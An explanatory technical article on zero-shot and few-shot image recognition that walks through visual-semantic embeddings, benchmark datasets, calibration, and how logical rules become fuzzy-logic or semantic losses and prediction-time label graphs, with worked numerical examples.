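# Logical Rules and Commonsense Knowledge in Zero-Shot and Few-Shot Recognition

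## What is being asked of a network that must recognise an unseen class?

In zero-shot learning, a model must label examples of classes for which it had no labelled training examples, using only a description of those classes. Most work on it concerns photographs, and the usual example is a zebra. Someone who has never seen a zebra, but knows what horses and stripes are, can pick one out of a row of pictures after hearing that it looks like a striped horse. *Contributions of Shape, Texture, and Color in Visual Recognition* (2022) splits the description further, into a horse's shape, a tiger's texture and a panda's colours. Since about 2009 researchers have tried to get the same result from machines, and some of them also supply class hierarchies, commonsense facts or logical rules. Accuracy often goes up when they do, but it is harder to establish how much of the rise comes from the knowledge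 itself.

An ordinary image classifier cannot use the sentence "a zebra looks like a striped horse". Its last layer holds one row of weights for each training class. The network turns a photograph into a list of numbers, multiplies that list by each row, and outputs the class with the largest result. If it was trained on forty animals, it labels a zebra photograph as one of those forty. Adding a row for zebras would not help, because training sets each row's weights using labelled pictures, and there are no labelled pictures of zebras.

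A seen class has labelled examples in training, and an unseen class has none. In plain zero-shot learning, every test image belongs to an unseen class, and the model picks among the unseen classes only. In generalised zero-shot learning, test images may come from seen or unseen classes, and the model picks among all of them. In few-shot learning, each new class comes with a few labelled examples, often one to five, and the case with exactly one is called one-shot learning. Chen, Geng and colleagues (2021) define all these terms formally in *Zero-shot and Few-shot Learning with Knowledge Graphs*. Side information is the general name for anything that describes the classes, apart from labelled examples.

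### Comparing a picture with a description

The solution is to compute the missing row from the class description. Most methods do this with a visual-semantic embedding, a vector space that holds both images and class descriptions.

First an image encoder turns the photograph x into a vector θ(x). In the large comparison of methods by Xian, Lampert and colleagues (2017), in *Zero-Shot Learning*, this vector has 2,048 numbers and comes from ResNet-101, a network pretrained on 1,000 classes of the image collection ImageNet. Next, the description of class y becomes a vector φ(y), for instance 85 numbers that record how furry, striped or hoofed the animal is. A similarity function then scores the pair. The simplest common choice is

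F(x, y) = θ(x)ᵀ W φ(y)

where W is a table of weights, here 2,048 by 85, which training adjusts on the seen classes until the right label outscores the wrong ones. At test time the class with the highest score wins.

The product W φ(y) is a list of 2,048 numbers that replaces the row of weights an ordinary classifier has for class y. Since all classes share the same W, a person who can write down 85 numbers for "zebra" can compute a usable row without any zebra photographs.

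An invented example with three attributes (hooves, stripes, mane) illustrates the last step. Let horse be (1, 0, 1), tiger (0, 1, 0) and zebra (1, 1, 1), and suppose the encoder and W together map a photograph to (0.9, 0.8, 0.7). The cosine similarity, which compares the directions of two vectors and ignores their lengths, is 0.81 with horse, 0.57 with tiger and 0.99 with zebra, so the predicted label is zebra. This prediction depends on the 0.8 for stripes. The network was trained on stripes only from tigers and other seen animals, so the method works to the extent that whatever it learned from them also responds to a zebra's stripes.

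Some methods map the image into the space of descriptions and compare them there. Others map the description into the space of images, partly to avoid "hubness", where a few class vectors are the nearest neighbours of far too many images. *Recent Advances in Zero-shot Recognition* (Fu, Xiang and colleagues, 2017) uses the word prototype for the vector that stands for a class. In few-shot learning, the prototype can be the average of the few example images.

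### What the side information can consist of

Chen, Geng and colleagues (2021), in a second survey, *Knowledge-aware Zero-Shot Learning*, sort side information by how much it can express, and note that the more expressive kinds tend to be harder to obtain. The main kinds are these:

- Attributes, such as "furry" or "striped", with a value for every class. They are accurate, but people have to supply them, and Nayak and Bach (2021), in *Zero-Shot Learning with Common Sense Knowledge Graphs*, put the labour for such a dataset at up to thousands of hours.
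- Word vectors, which a language model computes from large amounts of text. *Improving Zero Shot Learning Baselines with Commonsense Knowledge* (2020) turns each class name into 300 numbers this way. They cost almost nothing, but nothing guarantees that the vector for "zebra" encodes what a zebra looks like. In an early use of word vectors, Frome, Corrado and colleagues (2013), in *DeViSE*, reached hit rates of up to 10% across thousands of labels absent from training.
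- A class hierarchy, a tree of "is a kind of" relations: a zebra is an ungulate, an ungulate is a mammal. The usual source is WordNet, a lexical database of English.
- A knowledge graph, which stores facts as nodes joined by labelled edges. One edge may link the jaguar to the big cats and another may link it to forest and swamp, where it lives. ConceptNet is a large public graph of commonsense facts.
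- A logical rule, such as "if an image contains a zebra, the image belongs to the ungulates". This one comes from Manigrasso, Morra and Lamberti (2023), in *Fuzzy Logic Visual Network (FLVN)*.

The last item differs in kind from the others. Giving a network a fact is a separate intervention from training it to follow a rule, though papers often do both at once. Somebody could add "zebras are ungulates" to the class vector as an eighty-sixth number, but after training that number might have almost no influence on the scores. A rule based on this fact from WordNet raises the training loss whenever a picture scores high for zebra and low for ungulate, so training pushes the two scores into agreement.

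Some rules add no facts about animals. One rule in FLVN requires two images of the same class to share their attributes, and another allows exceptions ("there exists a zebra that is not agile"). Both only restrict how the network uses labels and attributes it already had. So when a model with hierarchy rules beats a model with attributes alone, the improvement might come from WordNet or from the logic, and the two scores are not enough to tell which.

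### The datasets

Three image datasets with attributes recur in this literature. The sizes below use the split into seen and unseen classes that Xian and colleagues proposed.

| Dataset | Content | Images | Seen classes | Unseen classes | Attributes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AWA2 | animals | 37,322 | 40 | 10 | 85 |
| CUB | bird species | 11,788 | 150 | 50 | 312 |
| SUN | types of scene | 14,340 | 645 | 72 | 102 |

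AWA2, SUN and CUB pose rather different problems. AWA2 (Animals with Attributes 2) has about 746 photographs per class, and its animals mostly look very different from one another. SUN, a dataset of scenes, has only 20 per class. CUB contains bird species that many people could not tell apart. WordNet has a usable hierarchy for the animals and the birds, but Manigrasso and colleagues found that it has none for the scenes, so experiments on SUN cannot use hierarchy rules.

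Xian and colleagues kept ImageNet's 1,000 standard classes out of the unseen sets because the image encoder has already trained on labelled pictures of them. This removes one source of leakage, though the benchmarks have other flaws. Zebra is one of the 1,000, so AWA2 reverses the textbook example, with zebra as a seen class and horse as one of the ten unseen classes.

ImageNet is the large-scale test. It has about 14 million images in some 21,000 classes, arranged along the WordNet hierarchy. The standard 1,000 are the seen classes, and researchers group the rest by distance from them: 1,509 classes within two steps in the hierarchy, 7,678 within three, and about 20,000 in all. Nayak and Bach count 1,549, 7,860 and 20,842, probably because some researchers discard classes that have no word vector. ImageNet's classes have no attributes, so methods must rely on word vectors or graphs. The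 best of ten methods in the 2017 comparison labelled 9.26% of images correctly on the two-step classes and 0.96% on the full set. These results are dated, but they give an idea of how much harder it is to recognise twenty thousand classes than ten animals.

### The pull towards seen classes

Methods that recognise unseen classes well in plain zero-shot learning can fail in the generalised version, where seen classes are also permitted answers. *An Empirical Study and Analysis of Generalized Zero-Shot Learning for Object Recognition* (Chao, Changpinyo and colleagues, 2016) tested existing methods in both settings, changing only the list of permitted answers. One of them, SynC, labelled 73.4% of images of unseen animals correctly when it could choose only from the ten unseen classes. When the forty seen classes were added, its accuracy on the same images fell to 0.4%, while its accuracy on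 seen animals stayed at 81.0%.

The cause lies in training. Each seen class's score rises on its own pictures and falls on those of the other seen classes, but no zebra photograph ever pushes the score for "horse" down. Scores for seen classes thus tend to come out higher across the board. The usual correction, which Chao and colleagues named calibrated stacking, subtracts a constant γ from the score of every seen class before picking the highest:

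label = the class c with the largest value of f_c(x) − γ·[c is seen]

where f_c(x) is the score of class c and the bracket equals 1 for a seen class and 0 otherwise. Suppose a zebra picture scores 0.92 for horse, a seen class in this example, and 0.88 for zebra. With γ = 0.1 the horse drops to 0.82 and the zebra wins. But a picture of a real horse that scores 0.90 for horse and 0.85 for zebra now comes out as a zebra too. A larger γ buys accuracy on unseen classes at the price of accuracy on seen ones. At γ = 0 nothing changes, and for a large enough γ the seen classes disappear from the running altogether.

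The constant has to come from validation data. Manigrasso and colleagues chose 0.7 for AWA2 and CUB and 0.4 for SUN. Calibration can change results enough to make a comparison between a calibrated model and an uncalibrated one unfair, which is a good reason to report results both with and without it, as *Classifier and Exemplar Synthesis for Zero-Shot Learning* (2018) does.

Because the two accuracies trade off, papers combine them. Let U be the accuracy on unseen classes and S the accuracy on seen classes, each averaged class by class, so that AWA2's 100 moles count for as much as its 1,645 horses. The harmonic mean is H = 2US/(U + S). A recent example comes from Manigrasso, Lamberti and Morra (2026), in *Boosting zero-shot learning through neuro-symbolic integration*, where one version of their network reaches U = 62.2 and S = 84.7 on AWA2:

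H = (2 × 62.2 × 84.7) / (62.2 + 84.7) = 10,536.7 / 146.9 = 71.7

The ordinary average would be similar, at 73.5. The two measures differ much more when one accuracy is very low. Direct Attribute Prediction, an early method that trains a separate classifier for each attribute, has the same S of 84.7 in the AWA2 results of Xian and colleagues, but its U is 0.0. Its ordinary average is still 42.4, while its harmonic mean is 0 because U multiplies the whole numerator. The same method labels 46.1% of the unseen animals correctly when the seen classes are not on the list.

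### What would count as help

A gain from added knowledge means little unless the model with rules is compared with a matched baseline. This baseline has the same side information, the same backbone (the image encoder) and the same tuning, including score calibration, but no rules.

A fair comparison also requires methods to train on the same images. In the transductive setting, training may use the test images with their labels removed, which alone can raise accuracy more than most rules do. When Xian and colleagues reran published code on AWA1, an older set of photographs of the same fifty animals, a method called GFZSL scored 80.4% without the unlabelled test images and 94.9% with them. Comparisons across settings are therefore misleading. In *Zero-Shot Learning with Knowledge Enhanced Visual Semantic Embeddings* (2020), attribute rules bring accuracy on AWA2's unseen classes to 64.0%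 in the transductive setting. The baseline scores 49.3% in that setting and 47.3% without test images, so measuring the gain from the lower figure would overstate the rules' effect by two points. Vision-language models such as CLIP, pretrained on images paired with text, make comparison harder still because their training data may well include the "unseen" classes.

Then there is chance. Two training runs of the same network, with different random starting points, give different accuracies. The network behind the worked example shows how much this matters. With labels and attributes only, it had U = 60.2 on AWA2. The version with U = 62.2 adds a single rule, the one about exceptions, which blanks out some of a class's weaker attributes and requires that some image still fit the class. The rule brings in no new facts and the architecture stays the same, so this is close to an ideal matched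 comparison, and the gain is 2.0 points. (H rises from 68.8 to 71.7 as printed, although the formula gives 69.6 for the first network's own U and S.)

Manigrasso and colleagues report no spread for these two versions. For their full model, which uses all the rules, U has a standard deviation of 2.99 points over three runs. If the two simpler versions vary as much, the difference between their three-run averages has a standard error of 2.99 × √(2/3), or about 2.4 points, which is larger than the gain. Reducing that error to one point would take about eighteen runs of each version, and a two-point improvement on unseen classes would then begin to be distinguishable from chance.

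## How does a logical rule become a loss term?

Training adjusts a network's weights by following the slope of a loss, so a rule can influence the weights only after it has been turned into a number that has a slope. *Deep Learning with Logical Constraints* (Giunchiglia, Stoian and Lukasiewicz, 2022) writes rules in the form ∀x (Shark(x) → Fish(x)), which means that every image showing a shark also shows a fish. In classical logic, such a formula is either true or false, and a small change to a weight nearly always leaves that value unchanged. Fuzzy logic gives the formula a degree of truth between 0 and 1, which can shift slightly when a weight does.

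*Logic Tensor Networks* (Badreddine, d'Avila Garcez and colleagues, 2020) describes the framework that Manigrasso and colleagues use for zero-shot learning. A Logic Tensor Network consists of one or more ordinary neural networks and a list of axioms, and training adjusts the networks' weights to make the axioms as true as possible. Labels are also written as axioms. For example, "this image is a tiger" is a formula whose truth value is the network's tiger score.

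### The tiger rule in numbers

Each predicate in the rule is a network output between 0 and 1. For example, a photograph might score 0.7 for tiger and 0.4 for carnivore. The two outputs cannot share a softmax (the function that turns a list of scores into probabilities summing to 1), because a tiger picture should score high on both. FLPN, a 2026 network by Manigrasso and colleagues, therefore uses a softmax for classes such as tiger and a separate function for broader groups such as carnivore. The separate function equals 1 when the image lies exactly on the group's prototype and falls as the distance grows.

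The connectives become arithmetic. With the product operators, which Badreddine and colleagues recommend, "not a" is 1 − a, "a and b" is ab, and "a or b" is a + b − ab. An implication a → b means "not a, or b", which works out as

truth of (a → b) = 1 − a + ab

For the photograph this is 1 − 0.7 + 0.28 = 0.58.

Training makes the rule truer by changing both scores at once. The derivative of the rule's truth with respect to the carnivore score is a, here +0.7, so raising that score makes the rule truer. The derivative with respect to the tiger score is −(1 − b), here −0.6, so lowering that score also makes the rule truer. A step of 0.1 along the gradient lowers the tiger score from 0.7 to 0.64 and raises the carnivore score from 0.4 to 0.47, which increases the truth of the rule to 0.66.

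If the photograph is labeled "tiger", the label counteracts the rule's effect on the tiger score. When the loss is the unweighted sum of the two axioms' shortfalls, the label contributes +1 to the derivative for tiger and the rule contributes −0.6, so the tiger score still rises. But the rule usually has a weight that somebody has to choose, and a weight above 1/0.6, or about 1.7, would make the tiger score fall on a picture of a tiger.

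Next comes "for every image". In practice this means every image in the current batch, and Badreddine and colleagues combine the n truth values t₁ … tₙ with

truth of (for all) = 1 − ( (1/n) Σ (1 − tᵢ)ᵖ )^(1/p)

With p = 1 this is the plain average. If the rule has truths 0.9 and 0.5 on two photographs, the average is 0.70. With p = 2, the squares of the shortfalls, 0.1 and 0.5, average 0.13. The square root is 0.36, so the result is 1 − 0.36 = 0.64. The photograph with the lower truth now gets five times as much gradient as the other. As p grows, the operator approaches the minimum, 0.5, and a single mislabelled or unusual photograph can dominate the batch. Manigrasso and colleagues start at p = 2 and raise it during training.

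The loss is one minus the truth of all the axioms taken together. If the tiger rule on the first photograph were the only axiom, the loss would be 0.42.

### Satisfying the rule by denying the tiger

When the tiger score is 0, the formula gives 1 − 0 + 0 = 1 whatever the carnivore score is. This matches classical logic, where an implication with a false premise is true, and it is the right result for a photograph of a teapot. But a network can also get a 1 on photographs of tigers by never predicting "tiger". The derivative with respect to the carnivore score equals the tiger score, so it is then 0 as well, and the rule gives the network no training signal about carnivores.

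van Krieken, Acar and van Harmelen (2020), in *Analyzing Differentiable Fuzzy Implications*, measured how much of the training signal goes in this direction. They trained a network on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, with labels for 1% of the images and rules such as "if x and y are both zeros, they show the same digit". With the product implication, about 92% of the total gradient lowered premises and only 8% raised conclusions.

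99% of the premise-lowering gradient was correct, since most pairs of digits are not two zeros. Accuracy rose from 95.0% without rules to 96.9% with them. So lowering the premise is usually the right correction when labels support every class, which is not the case when a class has no labels.

One remedy is to restrict which images the rule applies to. Badreddine and colleagues call this a guarded quantifier. In their example, a condition fails for the first of three objects and holds for the other two, and the conclusion has truth values of 0.2, 0.7 and 0.8. Written as an implication, the rule has an average truth value of (1 + 0.7 + 0.8)/3 = 0.83, because the first object counts as 1 when its condition fails. With a guard, the average covers only the last two objects, giving 0.75, and no gradient reaches the first.

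FLPN's hierarchy axiom has a similar restriction. It pairs each training image with that image's own label and group, so a zebra photograph never counts towards the tiger rule. As a result, a rule about an unseen class plays no part in training, because the class has no labelled images.

### Other arithmetic for the same rule

The product operators are one choice among many. Two other common families are named after the logicians Gödel and Łukasiewicz. The table applies each to the same photograph.

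| Operators | a and b | a → b | Truth at 0.7 and 0.4 | Derivative for tiger | Derivative for carnivore |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product | ab | 1 − a + ab | 0.58 | −0.6 | +0.7 |
| Łukasiewicz | max(0, a + b − 1) | min(1, 1 − a + b) | 0.70 | −1 | +1 |
| Gödel, read as "not a, or b" | min(a, b) | max(1 − a, b) | 0.40 | 0 | +1 |
| Gödel, standard implication | min(a, b) | 1 if a ≤ b, otherwise b | 0.40 | 0 | +1 |

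With Łukasiewicz operators, the gradients on the tiger and carnivore scores are equal in size until the carnivore score reaches the tiger score, and then both become zero. A weakness of these operators is that the gradient can also vanish for long conjunctions. If ten conditions each hold to degree 0.85, they sum to 8.5, but the sum must exceed 9 for the conjunction's truth value to be above 0. Both the truth value and the gradient are therefore 0. The product gives a truth value of 0.20 and still has a gradient for every condition.

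With Gödel operators, the loss changes only one score at a time. In the "not a, or b" version, it raises the carnivore score for the photograph above and leaves the tiger score unchanged. If the tiger score had been 0.5 instead of 0.7, the loss would have lowered only the tiger score.

In the experiment of van Krieken and colleagues, the standard Gödel implication reached 90.6%, below the network without rules, even though it never lowers the premise and so should prevent empty satisfaction. If an object scores 0.1 for raven and 0 for black, this implication raises "black" at full strength, although the object is almost certainly neither. The Łukasiewicz implication has the same derivative for the conclusion but also lowers the premise, and it reached 97.0%.

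Those figures are from 2020. *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems* (Takemura and Inoue, 2026) compares the operators on a different task, in which the network is trained on pairs of digit images labelled only with their sum. Digit accuracy, averaged over ten runs, was 91.7% with product operators, 87.5% with Łukasiewicz and 82.9% with Gödel. Gödel came last in both experiments, but product beat Łukasiewicz only in the newer one. Neither experiment involves zero-shot learning. Manigrasso and colleagues compared product operators with a version that works in logarithms on zero-shot benchmarks and found no consistent advantage.

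Choices that give good gradients tend to break some laws of logic. In *Analyzing Differentiable Fuzzy Logic Operators*, van Krieken, Acar and van Harmelen (2020) got their largest improvements from mixed sets of operators that break the usual logical laws. Badreddine and colleagues move truth values slightly away from 0 and 1 to avoid vanishing or exploding gradients, but as a result "a and true" no longer equals a exactly.

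*A Foundation for Differentiable Logics using Dependent Type Theory* (2026) still addresses this trade-off. It compares fuzzy logics, whose algebra logicians have studied for decades, with newer logics such as DL2, which came out of machine learning and starts from numerical comparisons. DL2 gives each statement a loss, with 0 meaning true. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) point out in *Learning with Logical Constraints but without Shortcut Satisfaction* that DL2 adds losses for "and" and multiplies them for "or". In the tiger rule, "not tiger" has a loss of 0.7 and "carnivore" has a loss of 0.6, so the rule's loss is 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42, the same as the product loss. For two rules broken to this extent, the DL2 loss is 0.84, while the product loss is 1 − 0.58², or 0.66.

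*Quantitative Linear Logic for Neuro-Symbolic Learning and Verification* (2026) aims for a middle position. It builds its connectives from sums and a smooth maximum, which are already common in machine learning, and keeps most of the laws of linear logic. Its experiments measure resistance to adversarial attacks, so it is unclear whether the logic would help with unseen classes.

*sLTN* (Rinaldi and Serafini, 2026) also extends Logic Tensor Networks. It adds named axes for time steps, positions in a sequence or nodes of a graph, and lets formulas quantify over them. One can then write "if the digit is complete in this frame, it is complete in the next". Without these axes the system reduces to the original one, so it changes nothing for single photographs with attribute lists. A class hierarchy is a graph, so one formula could perhaps cover all its edges, but the paper's examples are temporal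 and sequential.

### Semantic loss

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *A Semantic Loss Function for Deep Learning with Symbolic Knowledge*, start from probability. They treat each output as the chance that a statement is true, independently of the others, and ask how likely it is that a random draw satisfies the rule. Semantic loss is the negative logarithm of that probability:

loss = −log Σ (probability of each combination of true and false that satisfies the rule)

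The tiger rule has four possible combinations. Tiger and carnivore has probability 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.28, carnivore without tiger 0.12, neither 0.18, and tiger without carnivore 0.42. Only the last breaks the rule. The other three sum to 0.58, so the semantic loss is −ln 0.58 ≈ 0.545. The product implication also gave 0.58 for this rule, and the gradients of the two methods point the same way. Semantic loss is therefore just as open to empty satisfaction, because it is 0 whenever the probability of tiger is 0.

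The product operators and semantic loss give different values when a variable appears twice. "a and a" means the same as "a", and for a = 0.7 semantic loss gives it probability 0.7, while the product operators multiply and get 0.49. Rewriting a rule in an equivalent form can thus change a fuzzy loss but never a semantic one. Repeated variables are common in real rule sets because one class usually has several rules. Suppose the rules say that tigers are carnivores and that tigers are mammals, and an image scores 0.7 for tiger and 0.4 for each of the other two. The product operators give the pair of rules 0.58 × 0.58 = 0.34. The actual probability under Xu and colleagues' independence assumption is 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.41, because a picture that is not a tiger satisfies both rules together.

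Computing semantic loss exactly requires summing over all combinations of values that satisfy the rules. This is easy for two variables but can become infeasible for large rule sets, so Li and colleagues left semantic loss out of three of their four experiments.

### How can the rule reach a class with no images?

The loss described so far needs an image on which to compute the two scores. In ordinary zero-shot training, all the images show seen classes, so it is not obvious how a rule could improve the score for an unseen class such as zebra.

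The form of a rule limits how it can change a class's score. By definition, the truth value of a fuzzy implication never rises as its premise gets truer. "A zebra is an ungulate" has "zebra" as its premise, so its direct effect can only be to lower the zebra score or leave it unchanged. A rule can raise a class's score only indirectly, or if the class is in its conclusion.

FLPN uses the same weights to compute every class's prototype from its description, so if a rule changes these weights during training on tigers, the zebra prototype changes too.

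In the simplest version, the prototype is a table of weights W multiplied by the attribute vector. If a gradient step on tiger images shifts the tiger prototype by some vector, it shifts the zebra prototype by that vector times (tiger · zebra)/(tiger · tiger), where the dot means multiplying the attribute lists entry by entry and summing. With the earlier lists for hooves, stripes and mane, (0, 1, 0) for tiger, (1, 1, 1) for zebra and (1, 0, 1) for horse, the ratio is 1 for zebra and 0 for horse. The zebra prototype therefore moves exactly as far as the tiger's, because both animals have stripes, and the horse prototype does not move.

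This can hurt as well as help. If the carnivore rule moves the tiger prototype away from pictures with low carnivore scores, it also moves the zebra prototype away from them, even though zebra pictures should have low carnivore scores. The rule affects an unseen class to the extent that the class shares attributes with seen ones, whether or not the rule is true of that class. With 85 attributes and several layers, the effect is more diffuse, and the image encoder, which all classes also share, changes at the same time. Manigrasso and colleagues expect the class hierarchy to help place unseen classes correctly. Their hierarchy axiom covers only labelled images and those images' own classes, so any such help has to come through the shared weights.

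**A softmax that includes unseen classes.** The probabilities in a softmax sum to 1, so changing one affects the rest. Suppose the probabilities for a photograph are 0.7 for tiger, 0.2 for lion and 0.1 for lynx, where lynx is unseen. The carnivore rule lowers tiger's probability, which raises the other two. The derivative of the rule's truth with respect to lynx's raw score (its score before the softmax) is 0.6 × 0.7 × 0.1 = +0.042. For lion it is +0.084, because lion's probability was already twice lynx's.

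If the photograph is labelled tiger, the label axiom contributes −0.07 for lynx, and the net effect pushes lynx down. Every labelled image of a seen class does this to every unseen class in the softmax, which adds to the bias towards seen classes that calibration is meant to correct.

Including lynx in the outputs also allows the rule "a lynx is a carnivore" to be evaluated on images of seen classes. On a horse photograph with a carnivore score of 0.05, the rule lowers the lynx score with a derivative of −0.95. This is correct and possibly useful, because the network learns from examples that are not lynxes. The softmax formula given by Manigrasso and colleagues does not specify whether its sum covers unseen classes, so it is unclear whether the second route exists in their network.

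The most direct way to train an unseen class with a rule is to apply the rule to unlabelled images of that class. Take the rule "if it has hooves and stripes, it is a zebra", which has the class in its conclusion. Attribute detectors trained on seen animals might give an unlabelled zebra image 0.9 for hooves and 0.8 for stripes. The premise is then 0.72, the product of the two scores, and the derivative for zebra is +0.72, which pushes the zebra score up strongly. The rule also pushes both detectors' scores down on that image, so freezing the detectors may help. If the unlabelled images are the test images, this is the transductive setting.

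Rules that only require a definite answer are less helpful here. Xu and colleagues apply semantic loss to unlabelled images with the constraint that each image belongs to exactly one class. If a zebra picture scores 0.6 for horse and 0.4 for zebra, this loss raises the horse score and lowers the zebra score. It reinforces the higher-scoring class, which in generalised zero-shot learning tends to be a seen class.

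Li and colleagues tested this third route by removing the labels from all the sixes in MNIST and supplying the rule that an image is a 6 if it looks like a 9 when turned by 180 degrees. Every earlier method they tried, including semantic loss and DL2, recognised none of the sixes, and most satisfied the rule largely by avoiding "9" on the turned images. Their own loss uses weights learned during training to balance "not a 9" for the turned image against "a 6" for the original, and the model trained with it recognised 97.7% of the sixes.

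Takemura and Inoue repeated the test in 2026 with more methods and their own training set-up.

| Method | Accuracy on all digits | Sixes recognised | Turned sixes not labelled 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 88.4% | 0.0% | 33.0% |
| Logic Tensor Network | 60.5% | 7.8% | 99.6% |
| Semantic loss | 76.1% | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| Loss of Li and colleagues | 83.5% | 0.0% | 96.9% |
| DeepStochLog | 97.0% | 97.7% | 35.0% |
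| Takemura and Inoue's matrix method | 96.7% | 92.3% | 77.7% |

The Logic Tensor Network scored 28 points lower than using no rule. Nines are only about a tenth of the digits, so it must have lowered accuracy on other classes too. The network trained with the fourth row's loss recognised no sixes here, although the same loss had solved the problem for its inventors. Success seems to depend heavily on training details.

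Takemura and Inoue credit their result to tying each network output to exactly one logical statement. However, NeurASP, which does the same, also scored 0.0%, while DeepStochLog, which uses probabilistic grammars, succeeded without doing so. Takemura and Inoue conclude that the way a system optimises matters too. Their matrix method uses Łukasiewicz arithmetic, which pushes the conclusion as hard as the premise, and this may partly explain their result. The task is also easier than it looks because every unlabelled image the rule receives in their set-up is a six, whereas a realistic collection would mix seen and unseen classes.

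Suppose each class has its own yes-or-no output, with its own weights that are not computed from a description, and there are no unlabelled images. If no rule mentions lynx, the gradient for the lynx weights is zero and they keep their random starting values. If lynx is the premise of a rule, such as "if it is a lynx, it is a carnivore", training lowers the lynx score on every picture that does not look like a carnivore, and nothing raises it.

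The closest experiment has the same structure, though it is not a zero-shot test. He, Dai and Li (2022), in *Reduced Implication-bias Logic Loss for Neuro-Symbolic Learning*, trained a small network to predict the shape and colour of points from four clusters, using labels for shape only and the single rule "blue things are circles". In these data an object is blue exactly when it is a circle. The network predicted the colours correctly at the start, but after training it no longer predicted blue for anything. Three of the four clusters contain no circles, and training on each of their points lowered the predicted probability of blue. When the rule was reversed to "circles are blue", the network even got shapes wrong despite having labels for them, because predicting that a point is not a circle satisfies that rule.

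He and colleagues propose, among other remedies, squaring the loss for each example, so that examples which nearly satisfy the rule count for less. With one minus truth as the loss, a picture scoring 0.05 for tiger and 0 for carnivore has a loss of 0.05, and squaring multiplies its gradient by 0.1. For the photograph with scores of 0.7 and 0.4, the factor is 0.84. Squaring therefore removes most of the downward pressure from irrelevant pictures, but an unseen class also needs something to raise its score. No seen label can imply an unseen class, because the classes exclude one another. The premise would have to be a combination of attributes, such as hooves and stripes, and if the rule is true, no picture of a seen class has the full combination.

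## How can rules be built into the network or applied at prediction time?

A rule such as "an animal with hooves and stripes is a zebra" cannot raise the zebra score during training if no training picture shows both features. A system that applies the rule at prediction time can raise the score when it is given a zebra photograph. Applying rules at this stage also addresses another weakness of losses, which shape the weights during training but do not check the outputs afterwards. In *Semantic Probabilistic Layers for Neuro-Symbolic Learning*, Ahmed, Teso and colleagues (2022) describe a network that must find the shortest path across a game map. Even after training with semantic loss, some of its outputs are not valid paths.

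### Attribute detectors and a fixed table

*Learning to Detect Unseen Object Classes by Between-Class Attribute Transfer* (2009) splits recognition into two steps. The first trains one detector per attribute on the seen classes. The second uses a fixed table of every class's attributes to convert the detectors' outputs into a class, which can be one with no training photographs. Lampert, Nickisch and Harmeling (2013), in *Attribute-based classification for zero-shot learning of object categories*, describe the dataset built for this, Animals with Attributes (AWA1 in the first section). According to the dataset's page, ISTA's *A dataset for Attribute Based Classification*, the table derives from a classic matrix by Osherson, so it describes animals in general and not these photographs. For example, it includes the attribute "eats fish", which few photographs show.

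Suppose the detectors give a photograph 0.9 for hooves, 0.8 for stripes and 0.7 for mane. Each class's score is the product of the probabilities of its row in the table:

- zebra (hooves, stripes, mane): 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.504
- horse (hooves, no stripes, mane): 0.9 × 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.126
- tiger (no hooves, stripes, no mane): 0.1 × 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.024

Direct Attribute Prediction, the probabilistic form of the method, also corrects for how common each attribute is, which the example leaves out.

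Each row of the table works as a rule with the class in its conclusion, so it can raise an unseen class's score. The rule is only as accurate as the attribute detectors. If the stripes detector gives 0.1 on a zebra standing in shade, the zebra score drops to 0.063 and the horse score rises to 0.567. *Zero Shot Recognition with Unreliable Attributes* (2014) notes that a single decision tree over the attributes would be enough if the detectors were perfect. Because real detectors make mistakes, the paper trains random forests (collections of decision trees that vote) on the rows of the table and takes each detector's reliability into account.

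### Legal states in a label graph

The table connects attributes to classes but does not record relations among the classes. *Large-Scale Object Classification using Label Relation Graphs* (Deng, Ding and colleagues, 2014) puts both kinds of relation into one structure, the hierarchy-and-exclusion (HEX) graph. Every label is a node that is either on or off. A directed edge from dog to puppy means puppy can be on only if dog is on. An undirected edge between dog and cat means they cannot both be on. Labels with no edge or implied relation between them may overlap.

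The network gives each label i a score fᵢ. The probability of a full assignment y of ons and offs is

P(y | x) = (1/Z) · exp(sum of fᵢ over the labels that are on) · [y breaks no edge]

where the bracket is 1 for a legal assignment and 0 for an illegal one, and Z is the sum that makes the probabilities add up to 1. A label's marginal, its overall probability, is the sum over all the assignments in which it is on.

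In an example with the labels dog, puppy and cat, exp(f) is 2, 3 and 4 respectively. These are the odds each label would have on its own, so three independent outputs would give them probabilities of 0.67, 0.75 and 0.80. Together, these probabilities are inconsistent because puppy is likelier than dog, and dog and cat add up to well over 1. The table lists all eight assignments of the three labels, and its last column is for a softer version of the model, explained below.

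| Labels on | Weight from scores | Broken edge | HEX weight | Weight with q = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1 | | 1 | 1 |
| dog | 2 | | 2 | 2 |
| dog, puppy | 6 | | 6 | 6 |
| cat | 4 | | 4 | 4 |
| puppy | 3 | puppy without dog | 0 | 0.3 |
| dog, cat | 8 | dog with cat | 0 | 0.8 |
| puppy, cat | 12 | puppy without dog | 0 | 1.2 |
| dog, puppy, cat | 24 | dog with cat | 0 | 2.4 |
| Total | 60 | | 13 | 17.7 |

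Only four assignments are legal, with a total weight of 13. The marginals are 8/13 = 0.62 for dog, 6/13 = 0.46 for puppy and 4/13 = 0.31 for cat. Cat had the highest score but now comes last, because the evidence for puppy also counts as evidence for dog.

The assignment with dog on and puppy off is legal, so the model can give a picture of an unfamiliar breed a high probability for "dog" without having to choose a known breed. The model cannot predict the new breed unless the graph contains a node for it.

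For zero-shot learning, Deng and colleagues built a graph of all fifty animals and 85 attributes. The animals are mutually exclusive, "stripes" has a directed edge to zebra, and "eats fish" has an exclusion edge with zebra. The model trains on the class labels of forty animals and learns the attributes only indirectly, as hidden labels. Listing the legal assignments is infeasible because the attributes alone allow 2⁸⁵ combinations, but an exact algorithm computes the marginals by splitting the graph into small groups of labels.

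As under a loss, the rule "a zebra has stripes" cannot directly raise the zebra score here, but an unseen class like zebra can still win if other rules take more weight from its competitors. Suppose zebra and horse have equal scores and the odds of stripes are 4 to 1. Without rules, each animal has weight 5 (4 with stripes plus 1 without). The zebra rule reduces zebra's weight to 4, and the rule "a horse has no stripes" reduces horse's to 1, so zebra has 80% of their combined weight.

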